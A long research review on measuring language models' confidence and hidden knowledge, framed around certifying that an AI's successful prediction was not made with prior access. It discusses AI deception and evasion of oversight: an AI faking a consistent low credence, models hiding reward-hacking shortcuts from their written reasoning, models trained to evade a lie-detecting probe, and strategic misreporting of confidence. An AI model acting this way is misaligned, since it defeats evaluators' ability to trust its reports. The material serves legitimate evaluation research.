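Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident of something, they usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which would make no sense if they were only using shorthand for a number in the output. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models really have credences. They add that even if models do, the usual ways of measuring credences may not work, so most of the published figures could be false.

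The case for thinking that models have credences is that credences might explain what models can do. A model can find its way around a simulated room from written descriptions, perhaps because it has something like degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may only have picked up statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This suggests that the model carries some information about truth, though that information need not be a belief, let alone one held to some degree.

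Keeling and Street's objections to the measuring techniques are easiest to follow with their own example, the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

One can ask the model how confident it is, but a model writes by computing a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random. If it answers "75%", it might equally have answered "80%", so chance decides whether the answer matches its credence. This randomness is a good reason not to rely on one answer, but it only makes the measurement noisy.

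One can instead ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often the model names Fincher. That frequency depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and "no" 0.25 at temperature 1 gives "yes" 0.90 at temperature 0.5 and 0.63 at temperature 2. Users can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes the answers agree more. Keeling and Street think one can avoid both distortions by sampling from all tokens at the temperature used in training. Even then, they know of no reason why the frequency of an answer should equal a credence. For example, a person who thinks rain is 60% likely may well say yes every time they have to answer yes or no.

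The remaining technique is to read the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so one would have to add their probabilities. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". The probabilities also change when one rewords the question without changing its meaning.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

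In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) accept that any single output is an imperfect measure of belief, and ask whether many outputs indicate the same belief. If a model acts as though it has a credence about some case, its answers to many different questions about that case should be consistent enough for an observer to predict them from one number.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response. Each domain had 500 cases, and they collected 16 outputs on each case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

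One decision was a plain one, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in matched threes. For example, the model had to decide

- whether to screen the patient, given an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%;
- whether to accept a bet that gained 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not;
- whether to screen the patient if missing a case was nine times as costly as a needless screening.

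Anyone who cares only about the expected result should say yes to all three if their credence is above 10% and no to all three if it is below, because at exactly 10% the bet's expected gain is zero (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1). The other sets worked the same way, with thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden belief z, a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability the model states varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no question j, they assume that

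logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The numbers α_j and β_j belong to the question and stay the same for every case. β_j has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together they fix a threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β_j determines how sharply the model switches there. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β_j of 4, the model would say yes about 4% of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90% of the time when z is 0.3.

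Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For the new cases, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for the weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate on a domain, or a way of framing the decision, that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting.

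They also measured how much predictive performance they lost by asking only for a probability. For the best models, that one answer gave more than 90% of the performance from using all the other outputs. So for strong models, the randomness of stated confidence matters less than Keeling and Street feared. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence is a better guide to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. That is a problem for someone who wants correct answers, but less so for evaluators of a risky prediction, who want to know what the AI expected, right or wrong.

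Weaker models' choices need more careful interpretation, because their credence threshold for accepting a bet was often higher than for making an equivalent decision without one. An evaluator who relied on bets would therefore have underestimated these models' confidence. The strongest models showed hardly any difference between the two thresholds.

### Whose belief, and when

If evaluators asked the AI 16 such questions about the superconductor it predicted, z would be the AI's current credence in the outcome. An AI that believes its theory and one that has simulated the compound with ordinary physics can have equally high credences. A bet that evaluators cancel if the theory turns out to be true would distinguish these two AIs. But settling that bet requires finding out whether the theory is true, which the prediction was supposed to help with.

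The alternative is to measure the model's baseline credence by questioning fresh copies that don't have the theory. Another of Smolin and Wilder's results complicates this. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason through each of 30 cases per domain in five separate runs, without committing to a number. They then drew five independent probability estimates from each run's reasoning. Estimates based on the same reasoning resembled each other, and differences between runs typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case. Evidence from one run still helped to predict the answers in another, but usually less well than evidence from the same run.

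The AI's credence therefore depends partly on the particular run. A copy started later with the same information may reach a different credence, and evaluators can't go back and question the AI as it was in the original run before it had the theory.

The variation between copies is informative about prior access, though. Suppose evaluators let 20 fresh copies work on the compound for as long as the original did. Nineteen end with a credence of 0.04, while one thinks of a simulation, runs it and ends at 0.95. That copy found a way to the answer without the theory, so the original may have found it too. The average credence is still below 0.09, which could be mistaken for ignorance, so evaluators should instead count how many copies come to expect the outcome. If none of 300 independent runs does, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a hundred would. They need about that much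 assurance for a prediction with a 5% chance of coming true by luck. This inference also assumes that every copy reveals what it has found, and if a model conceals its findings, its copies will probably all do the same.

### When words and actions disagree

Earlier studies found much less agreement between models' stated confidence and their behaviour. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Nearly all the models had bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so they understood the task. Seeing the market's odds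 does not easily explain the result either, since a forecaster who moves part of the way towards the market price should bet less but stay on the same side.

A model's calibration did little to predict its consistency across Pal and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't infer from an AI's good forecasting record that it acts on its stated credences. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models can often describe their uncertainty accurately and still act as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties are severe.

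Some of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder comes from the age of the models, since the weaker models they tested were also incoherent. The studies also used different standards. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet given the model's stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder estimated each question's threshold from the model's own answers, so a model whose threshold is always too high can still count as coherent.

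*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that is more useful here, because it can show that a model has information its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives 50 patients the same 30% probability of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model had information about them that the 30% didn't reflect. If the 30% had reflected all the model's information, its diagnoses would not have helped predict which of the 50 patients were ill.

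Yamin and colleagues gave four models four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 or 6% for the other three models, though for two of those three the true figure could be zero.

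Zhu and Griffiths (2024) showed in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models also break the rules of probability, in much the same ways as people do. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models now mostly obey the basic rules within one conversation, but their answers across conversations are often inconsistent. The consistency within a conversation may arise mostly because the model can see its previous answers. To test whether a model's credences are coherent, evaluators should therefore ask each question in a new conversation.

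Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways in which models can take in new evidence. Some produced nearly the change in belief that Bayes's theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results than exact Bayesian calculation, which indicates that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was wrong. Evaluators should therefore be careful about calculating an AI's baseline credence from other probabilities it has stated, because even correct arithmetic could give a number that the AI would not have used.

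### A pretended credence

Suppose the AI has read the measurement of the superconductor in an obscure thesis, and its credence in the outcome is 0.97. To make its prediction look risky, it answers every question as an AI with a credence of 0.04 would. It states 4%, chooses "very unlikely", and turns down the bet at 19 to 1, because that bet would lose points on average if the probability were 4%. All 16 outputs fit a z of 0.04. They may fit it better than an honest AI's outputs would, because this AI has picked an exact number and answers every question to match it.

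Smolin and Wilder's formula can't distinguish an AI's real credence from one it is pretending to have. The formula connects z only to the answers, so z is whatever number governs them, whether the AI believes it or not. Adding a second hidden number for the real credence wouldn't help if none of the 16 answers depends on it. Yamin and colleagues say their own tests have the same limitation, since a sophisticated agent could pass them while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

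This problem is worse with more capable models. Faking a credence consistently across a dozen differently worded decisions takes skill, and a weak model would probably slip. The models whose behaviour best fits a single credence are therefore also the most able to choose which credence their behaviour suggests.

There is some evidence that models choose the confidence they state for its effect on others. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their chances of winning a debate. When the bets were public and a model's private reasoning contained a figure, the confidence it announced differed from that figure about 20% of the time. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically. Researchers have also deliberately trained a more worrying kind of model as a test case, which withholds an answer only when its overseer lacks it (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues,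 *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

Evaluators would gain nothing by treating a credence as just a summary of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street call this the behaviourist view and note that many economists hold it. On this view, if the AI made every choice as though its credence were 0.04, then 0.04 would be its credence, and a certificate that the AI was uncertain would be correct by definition. But the prediction was going to come true because somebody had already measured the compound, so the certificate would still give the theory undeserved credit.

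An AI also can't profit from what it knows if it pretends not to know it in every choice it makes. Columbus could have told the Jamaican islanders that he was unsure whether God would darken the moon, and he could have refused to bet on it, but he would still have called the meeting for the day of the eclipse. Similarly, an AI that has read the thesis has to announce this compound rather than one of a thousand others, and evaluators may learn more from that choice than from its answers about probability.

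### What the AI writes while it reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for signs of prior access. The reasoning accounts for about half of the variation in what a model then says, so it is evidently closely related to what the model believes. An AI would also find it hard to simulate the compound without writing anything down.

But training can teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

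Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and separate from any model Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

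We can estimate how much such a change would reduce the value of the reasoning to evaluators. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that the AI had prior access if its theory is false, and find no mention of access in the reasoning. Nobody has measured how often models leave out prior access, but assume it is as often as this model left out its shortcuts. The probability of access then falls to about 1.2% at the earlier rate and 3.9% at the later one. If the prediction had a 5% chance of coming true by luck, a success would raise a credence of 0.10 in the theory to 0.64 at the earlier rate and 0.56 at the later one. Without the reasoning, the credence would rise only to 0.43, so the reasoning is worth reading even after such a change.

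The comparison is probably too generous for knowledge that an AI picked up in training. Shortcuts and simulations usually take several steps, but an AI that remembers a measurement may have no steps to write down. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

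### When behaviour can support a certificate

Evaluators do best to question the AI before it has anything to hide. Suppose they ask fresh copies of the model about 200 untested compounds, including the one that matters, and no copy has seen the theory or knows that a prediction is at stake. A copy that has read the thesis then has no particular reason to conceal that. The evaluators can make concealment even less likely by never rewarding the model, in training or afterwards, for predictions that look risky. If they have rewarded it for such predictions, every copy may have learned to seem unsure about everything.

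Evaluators can also ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as which of the 200 compounds will superconduct, and check the replies once the laboratory has the results. This matters because a model that withholds only what its overseers don't know will, like an evaluation simulator, pass any test for which they already have the answers. Suppose the copies give every compound a 5% chance of superconducting and then choose 20 of them to make first. The evaluators make all 200, and ten superconduct, as the stated credences implied. If the copies had chosen blindly, about one of the ten should be among their 20. If eight are, the odds against this happening by chance are more than ten million to one, and the copies knew much more than they said. This is Yamin and colleagues' test, except that the answers become known only after the copies reply. It works only because the copies don't have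 the theory, since with it they might choose well because the theory was true.

Evaluators can also check the AI's past theories, without asking it about its beliefs. Suppose it has proposed 100 theories that have since proved false, and each made one prediction that evaluators gave a 5% chance. About five of those predictions should have come true by luck. If 15 did, something other than luck or a true theory was helping the AI, and prior access in about one case in ten would account for the excess. However, the evaluators need to have refuted the theories by means other than these predictions. If a theory usually counts as false because its prediction failed, the sample will contain too few successes and make access look rarer than it is. Some of the extra successes may also come from false theories that were close to the truth. The record is a guide to the next prediction only if the AI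 is no more inclined to use hidden knowledge when more depends on the result.

If the 20 choices turn out no better than chance, that is evidence that the model didn't know the answers, since a model that knew them would have had to choose badly on purpose. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the model would lose by choosing badly, and therefore on whether evaluators can reward honest forecasts well enough. A model willing to waste its choices on all 200 compounds to hide what it knew about one of them would pass, because its behaviour would look the same as that of a model that knew nothing about any of them.

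## Reading the AI's uncertainty from its internal activations

An AI that hides what it knows in all its answers and choices must still hold that knowledge somewhere. A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Anyone who runs the model can record all of these numbers, which are called activations. Evaluators could therefore search them for signs that the AI recognises the right answer about its superconductor while claiming not to know it. They could also save the activations from the original run and examine those from before the AI thought of its theory.

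### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small model that takes only activations as input, not words, and estimates one property, such as whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether people believe a claim they are thinking about.

The usual way to train one has four steps:

1. Collect statements that people already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
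2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations φ at the last token, in one chosen layer.
3. Find weights θ and a constant b that make p = σ(θ·φ + b) close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here θ·φ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Test the probe on statements left out of the training.

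Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88.

The probe was trained to match the truth, not the AI's degree of belief, so its output of 0.88 may not be the AI's credence in the statement. An output near 0.5 could mean that the AI is unsure, or that it is quite sure but the probe's weights don't pick up whatever records its opinion.

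### A method that rewards decisive answers

Labelled training works only for statements that people can check. In 2022 a group at Berkeley and Peking University found a way to do without labels, which they called contrast-consistent search. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start with a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They record the model's activations for both versions. One difference between the two is simply the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. They then look for a probe that does well on a measure of error, the loss. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ its probability that the "No" version is true, the loss for one question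 is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs and is zero only if the probe gives one of the two versions a probability of zero.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%.

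But the second term makes the method a poor way to certify uncertainty. Suppose the AI thinks the compound has a 40% chance of superconducting, and a probe correctly gives 0.4 for "Yes" and 0.6 for "No". The first term is zero, but the second is 0.16, so the loss penalises a perfectly accurate probe. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by ten keeps the sum of the two probabilities at one but turns the 0.4 into 0.017, which cuts the loss almost to zero. The AI would then look nearly certain that the compound would fail, and its prediction would look far riskier than it was. An AI with a credence of 0.6 would look nearly certain that the compound would superconduct.

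The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe with the two ends swapped has the same loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some answers. Evaluators who chose the wrong labelling would read a credence of 0.97 as 0.03.

Other probes also have trouble with indecision. In one experiment in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the study's true-or-false probe separated true statements from false ones well, but it also assigned confident scores to statements that were neither. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, methods including contrast-consistent search produced about as much confidence on political opinions as on maths. For comparison, they also trained a probe on labelled data, with 0.5 as the target for the opinions. Evaluators could do the same for uncertainty, but they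 would first have to know which questions the AI was undecided about.

Baseline credence, the credence the AI would have without its theory, may be even harder to find without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. In one test, the experimenters pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and used the method to sort poems by quality. It did no better than guessing, because nothing led the model to connect quality with the sun. Truth helps a model with many tasks, but baseline credence may not, so the method may fail to find it too.

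### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can find the truth in models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model that sees Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 quirky models.

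The probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the labels, and tested on Bob's hardest. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On average, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on the easy questions closed 75% of that gap, scoring about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89%. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained the way its inventors intended, on all the questions without labels.

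These models still represented the right answer, mostly in their middle layers, even when they gave the wrong one. That was encouraging, but the wrong answers are a learned response to the name "Bob", and quirky models have no incentive to hide the truth. The scores also measure only whether a probe ranks true statements above false ones, so a probe could score a perfect 1 even if all its credences were far too high or too low.

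### Recognising the answer among decoys

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's activations to look for knowledge it is concealing. It adapts a test sometimes given to suspects, in which examiners show the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method takes multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and averages the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. On a new question, the model seems to recognise the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of this average difference.

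When prompts told eight models to answer against their knowledge, the method identified the right option with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, where guessing would give 0.25. It scored 0.85 to 0.93 on three models that Dingeto or others had altered to withhold answers, but only 0.63 on the hidden answers of one that imitated a weaker model.

Evaluators could show the announced temperature and three others to a fresh copy of the AI that hasn't been given the theory. Suppose the method picks the announced temperature 85% of the time if the AI has read the measurement and 30% of the time if it hasn't. Suppose also that the evaluators initially put the probability of prior access at 10% if the theory is false. If the method picks a different temperature, that probability falls to about 2.3%. A successful prediction with a 5% chance of coming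 true by luck would then raise their probability for the theory from 10% to 61%, compared with 43% without the test. If the method picks the announced temperature, the probability of prior access rises only to 24%, because the method would often pick it even if the AI hadn't read the measurement.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. An AI that prepares consistent answers and bets does not, by doing so, change its activations.

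### Asking another model to read the activations

A list of decoys is useful only if evaluators know what to ask about. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Evaluators could ask such an oracle how likely the AI thought superconductivity was. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, which included answering questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

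One test used a game in which a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) recovered the word in an early version of the game, both using the model's text alone and using its internals (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). On a later set of 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

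*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, but the resulting oracles still make things up frequently. A partial remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. Evaluators want to know how sure the AI was, but agreement between replies indicates how sure the oracle is. Ten different replies about the superconductor could mean that the AI was undecided or that the oracle can't interpret its activations.

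Bauer and colleagues also report that some oracles answer "No" to many yes-or-no questions whatever the activations contain. Evaluators who asked such an oracle whether the AI already knew the result could get a "No" by default, which would wrongly reassure them that the prediction was risky. Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing how strongly the oracle leans towards "Yes" in different cases. An oracle may also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from the text alone. Like the human simulator, it would then give the answer that any reader of the transcript would give.

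### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even a probe that predicts the truth very well may not have found anything the AI believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* On subjects where the model ought to know the answer, the readings should mostly be right.
- *Coherence.* A statement and its negation should get opposite readings, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its reading.
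- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use.* The model should draw on the state when it decides what to write.

The first two came from an earlier paper by the same philosophers, *Still no lie detector for language models*, which found that existing probes failed when sentences contained "not". One well-known probe had been trained only on sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". Its accuracy on a set of common facts was above 80%, but dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy dropped even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences.

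They also objected that contrast-consistent search relies on consistency rules that many properties other than truth at least nearly satisfy. "True and easy to check online" comes close, and so does "believed by most Westerners". For an AI under test, "what the evaluators would conclude" could satisfy them too. The search may find any of these instead of truth, and they all match the truth on the statements that people can check.

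Uniformity matters to evaluators because they must test a probe on familiar subjects and then rely on it for predictions about a compound nobody has made. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Even among statements about cities, the direction that separates true from false seems to differ between plain sentences and negated ones.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and observing what the model does. Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option, and one model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is good evidence that the direction has some influence on the answer, but not that the model relies on it alone.

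None of this settles which internal number is the AI's credence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar compared the direction that predicts whether a model's answer is correct with the direction behind the confidence it states. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so they were almost unrelated. A certificate based on one could therefore contradict one based on the other. The standard of use suggests choosing whichever direction governs the model's decisions, but a model might use both.

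Herrmann and Levinstein mention in a footnote what may be the best test for uncertainty, which is to probe a model on whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. No model could have good grounds for a firm opinion on this, so a probe that gives a confident answer is not measuring a reasonable credence.

### The circle comes back

Suppose a probe gives 0.05 for the superconductor. To trust that figure, evaluators need to have seen the probe give 0.05 when the AI's credence was 0.05, but they have no independent record of its credences. If they check the probe against what the AI says, they are relying on the testimony the probe was supposed to replace.

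Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found the same circularity in research on lie detection at the AI Security Institute. Testing a lie detector requires showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they already have some way of detecting. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had built for such tests, and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own.

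Cooney and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training 13 models that reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Two kinds of probe scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models told to lie, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. Another AI that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave that AI an unfair advantage. They conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

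Uncertainty is harder to label than a lie, because evaluators need to know the degree of belief. Games of chance provide some known values. An AI that knows an urn contains 30 black tickets and 70 white ones should have a credence of 0.3 that the next ticket drawn will be black, and urns with different mixes would provide other values. But the prompt contains the number 30, and a probe might detect that instead of the credence. The model might also represent doubt about whether a compound superconducts differently from doubt about a lottery, so success on urns wouldn't show that the probe was right about superconductors.

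### Finding nothing

Evaluators who want to certify ignorance hope to find no signal, and a broken probe also produces no signal.

In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, including each person's favourite food and sport. The models could answer more than 80% of open questions about these people. Given the activations produced by a person's name, the oracle answered the same sort of question correctly about 14% of the time for the models with public weights and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Evaluators who took the oracle's failures as proof that the models didn't know the answers would usually have been wrong. The models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the information may not have been present in the activations until the models were asked the right question.

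Methods meant to remove knowledge from a model raise a similar doubt. After one such procedure, Dingeto's measure of recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. But other researchers have used a little further training to recover much of the knowledge that these procedures seemed to remove. A probe can therefore show low recognition even when the model is close to being able to answer.

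The hardest case is an AI that could work out the answer but hasn't done so. A probe that finds nothing is correct, because the AI doesn't know the answer yet, but the AI may calculate it a minute later. If evaluators probe a fresh copy that has not had time to simulate the compound, they learn very little about the original, which may have had two days. They would need to take readings throughout the original run, until the AI formed its theory. Even then, a long simulation may save its result in a file, and the activations will contain that result only when the AI reads the file.

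### Planting knowledge on purpose

The best way to address these difficulties is to create the knowledge deliberately. Evaluators can invent a measurement for some other compound, train one copy of the AI on documents that report it, and keep those documents from a second copy. They then know which copy has the information without asking it, and can count how often the probe tells the copies apart. As with runs of fresh copies, evaluators need about 300 planted facts without a miss to show that the probe misses fewer than one in a hundred, and Dingeto's method would have missed dozens of them.

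Models seem to believe planted facts readily if the facts are plausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents that each began with a notice saying somebody had inserted the document to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened the models' beliefs only when the facts were egregiously false. An invented temperature for an obscure compound is quite plausible, so it should be easy to plant.

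But evaluators have to check that the copy believes the figure and doesn't just repeat it. Cooney and colleagues tested an older model that others had trained to believe its user was a woman, and in new situations it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Their own two base models, given the same kind of training, acted on the planted belief in 60% and 78% of new situations. If a probe fails to find a planted belief, the reason may be that the training only partly instilled it.

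Most published tests use fairly small models, but evaluators will want to judge much stronger ones. Encouragingly, when Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models instructed to lie, all their detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. They didn't test whether the same holds for lies learned in training. Evaluators can avoid much of the guesswork by planting facts in copies of the AI they are judging. Their findings will then apply to that AI's memory for facts, as long as it treats a planted fact like one it came across by itself.

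The probe's results will become unreliable if training teaches the AI to evade it. Dingeto trained a model to do this, and the measure of recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer 71% of the questions when given the right trigger. A developer could accidentally produce such a model by rejecting every version in which the probe found prior access and continuing to train the rest. Evaluators should therefore keep the probe out of training and use it only to judge the finished system.

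Planting a result also tests only whether the probe can detect something the AI has read. To test whether it can detect an answer the AI worked out, evaluators could instead plant premises, such as three documents that together imply the temperature, and see whether the probe reacts when a copy of the AI combines them. The secret-word models come close to this, since the word never appeared in their training data and they had to infer it from hints. But evaluators can plant premises only for derivations they understand, and a stronger AI may reach the result in a way they don't understand.

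## Whether incentives can make hiding knowledge too costly

An AI that pretends not to know a result gives up whatever it could have earned by using that knowledge. If evaluators reward accurate forecasts, the AI loses some reward whenever it understates its confidence, and evaluators can try to make that loss larger than anything it gains by looking uncertain. To do this, they have to know what the AI wants, but they don't have to believe what it tells them or find its beliefs in its activations.

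### What a false report costs

A *proper scoring rule* is a rule for scoring probability forecasts under which reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. The rule that economists use most, according to Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, comes from a score that Glenn Brier published in 1950. Suppose the AI reports a probability r that its compound will superconduct. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the compound does and r² if it doesn't. If the AI's real credence is p, it expects a penalty of

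p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (p − r)² + p(1 − p).

The AI's report r doesn't affect p(1 − p), so the AI minimizes its expected penalty by reporting p, which makes (p − r)² zero. Any other report raises the expected penalty by (p − r)².

Schlag and colleagues describe a market that gives the same result and makes the reason easier to see. Somebody sells tickets that pay 1 if the compound superconducts. The price rises steadily from 0, and the AI buys 0.02 of a ticket for every 0.01 rise until it decides to stop. An AI with a credence of 0.9 values a ticket at 0.9, so it should keep buying until the price reaches 0.9. If it stops at 0.2, it misses 1.4 tickets with an average expected profit of 0.35 each. It therefore gives up 0.49 in expected profit, which matches the formula's (0.9 − 0.2)².

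Suppose the evaluators certify a prediction as risky if the AI reports 0.2 or less. The AI with a credence of 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.09 if it is honest and 0.58 if it reports 0.2, so it will lie whenever a certificate is worth more than 0.49 to it. If the certificate has value only when the prediction comes true, it is also worth more to an AI whose prediction was not risky. An AI with a credence of 0.9 expects to collect that value nine times as often as one with a credence of 0.1.

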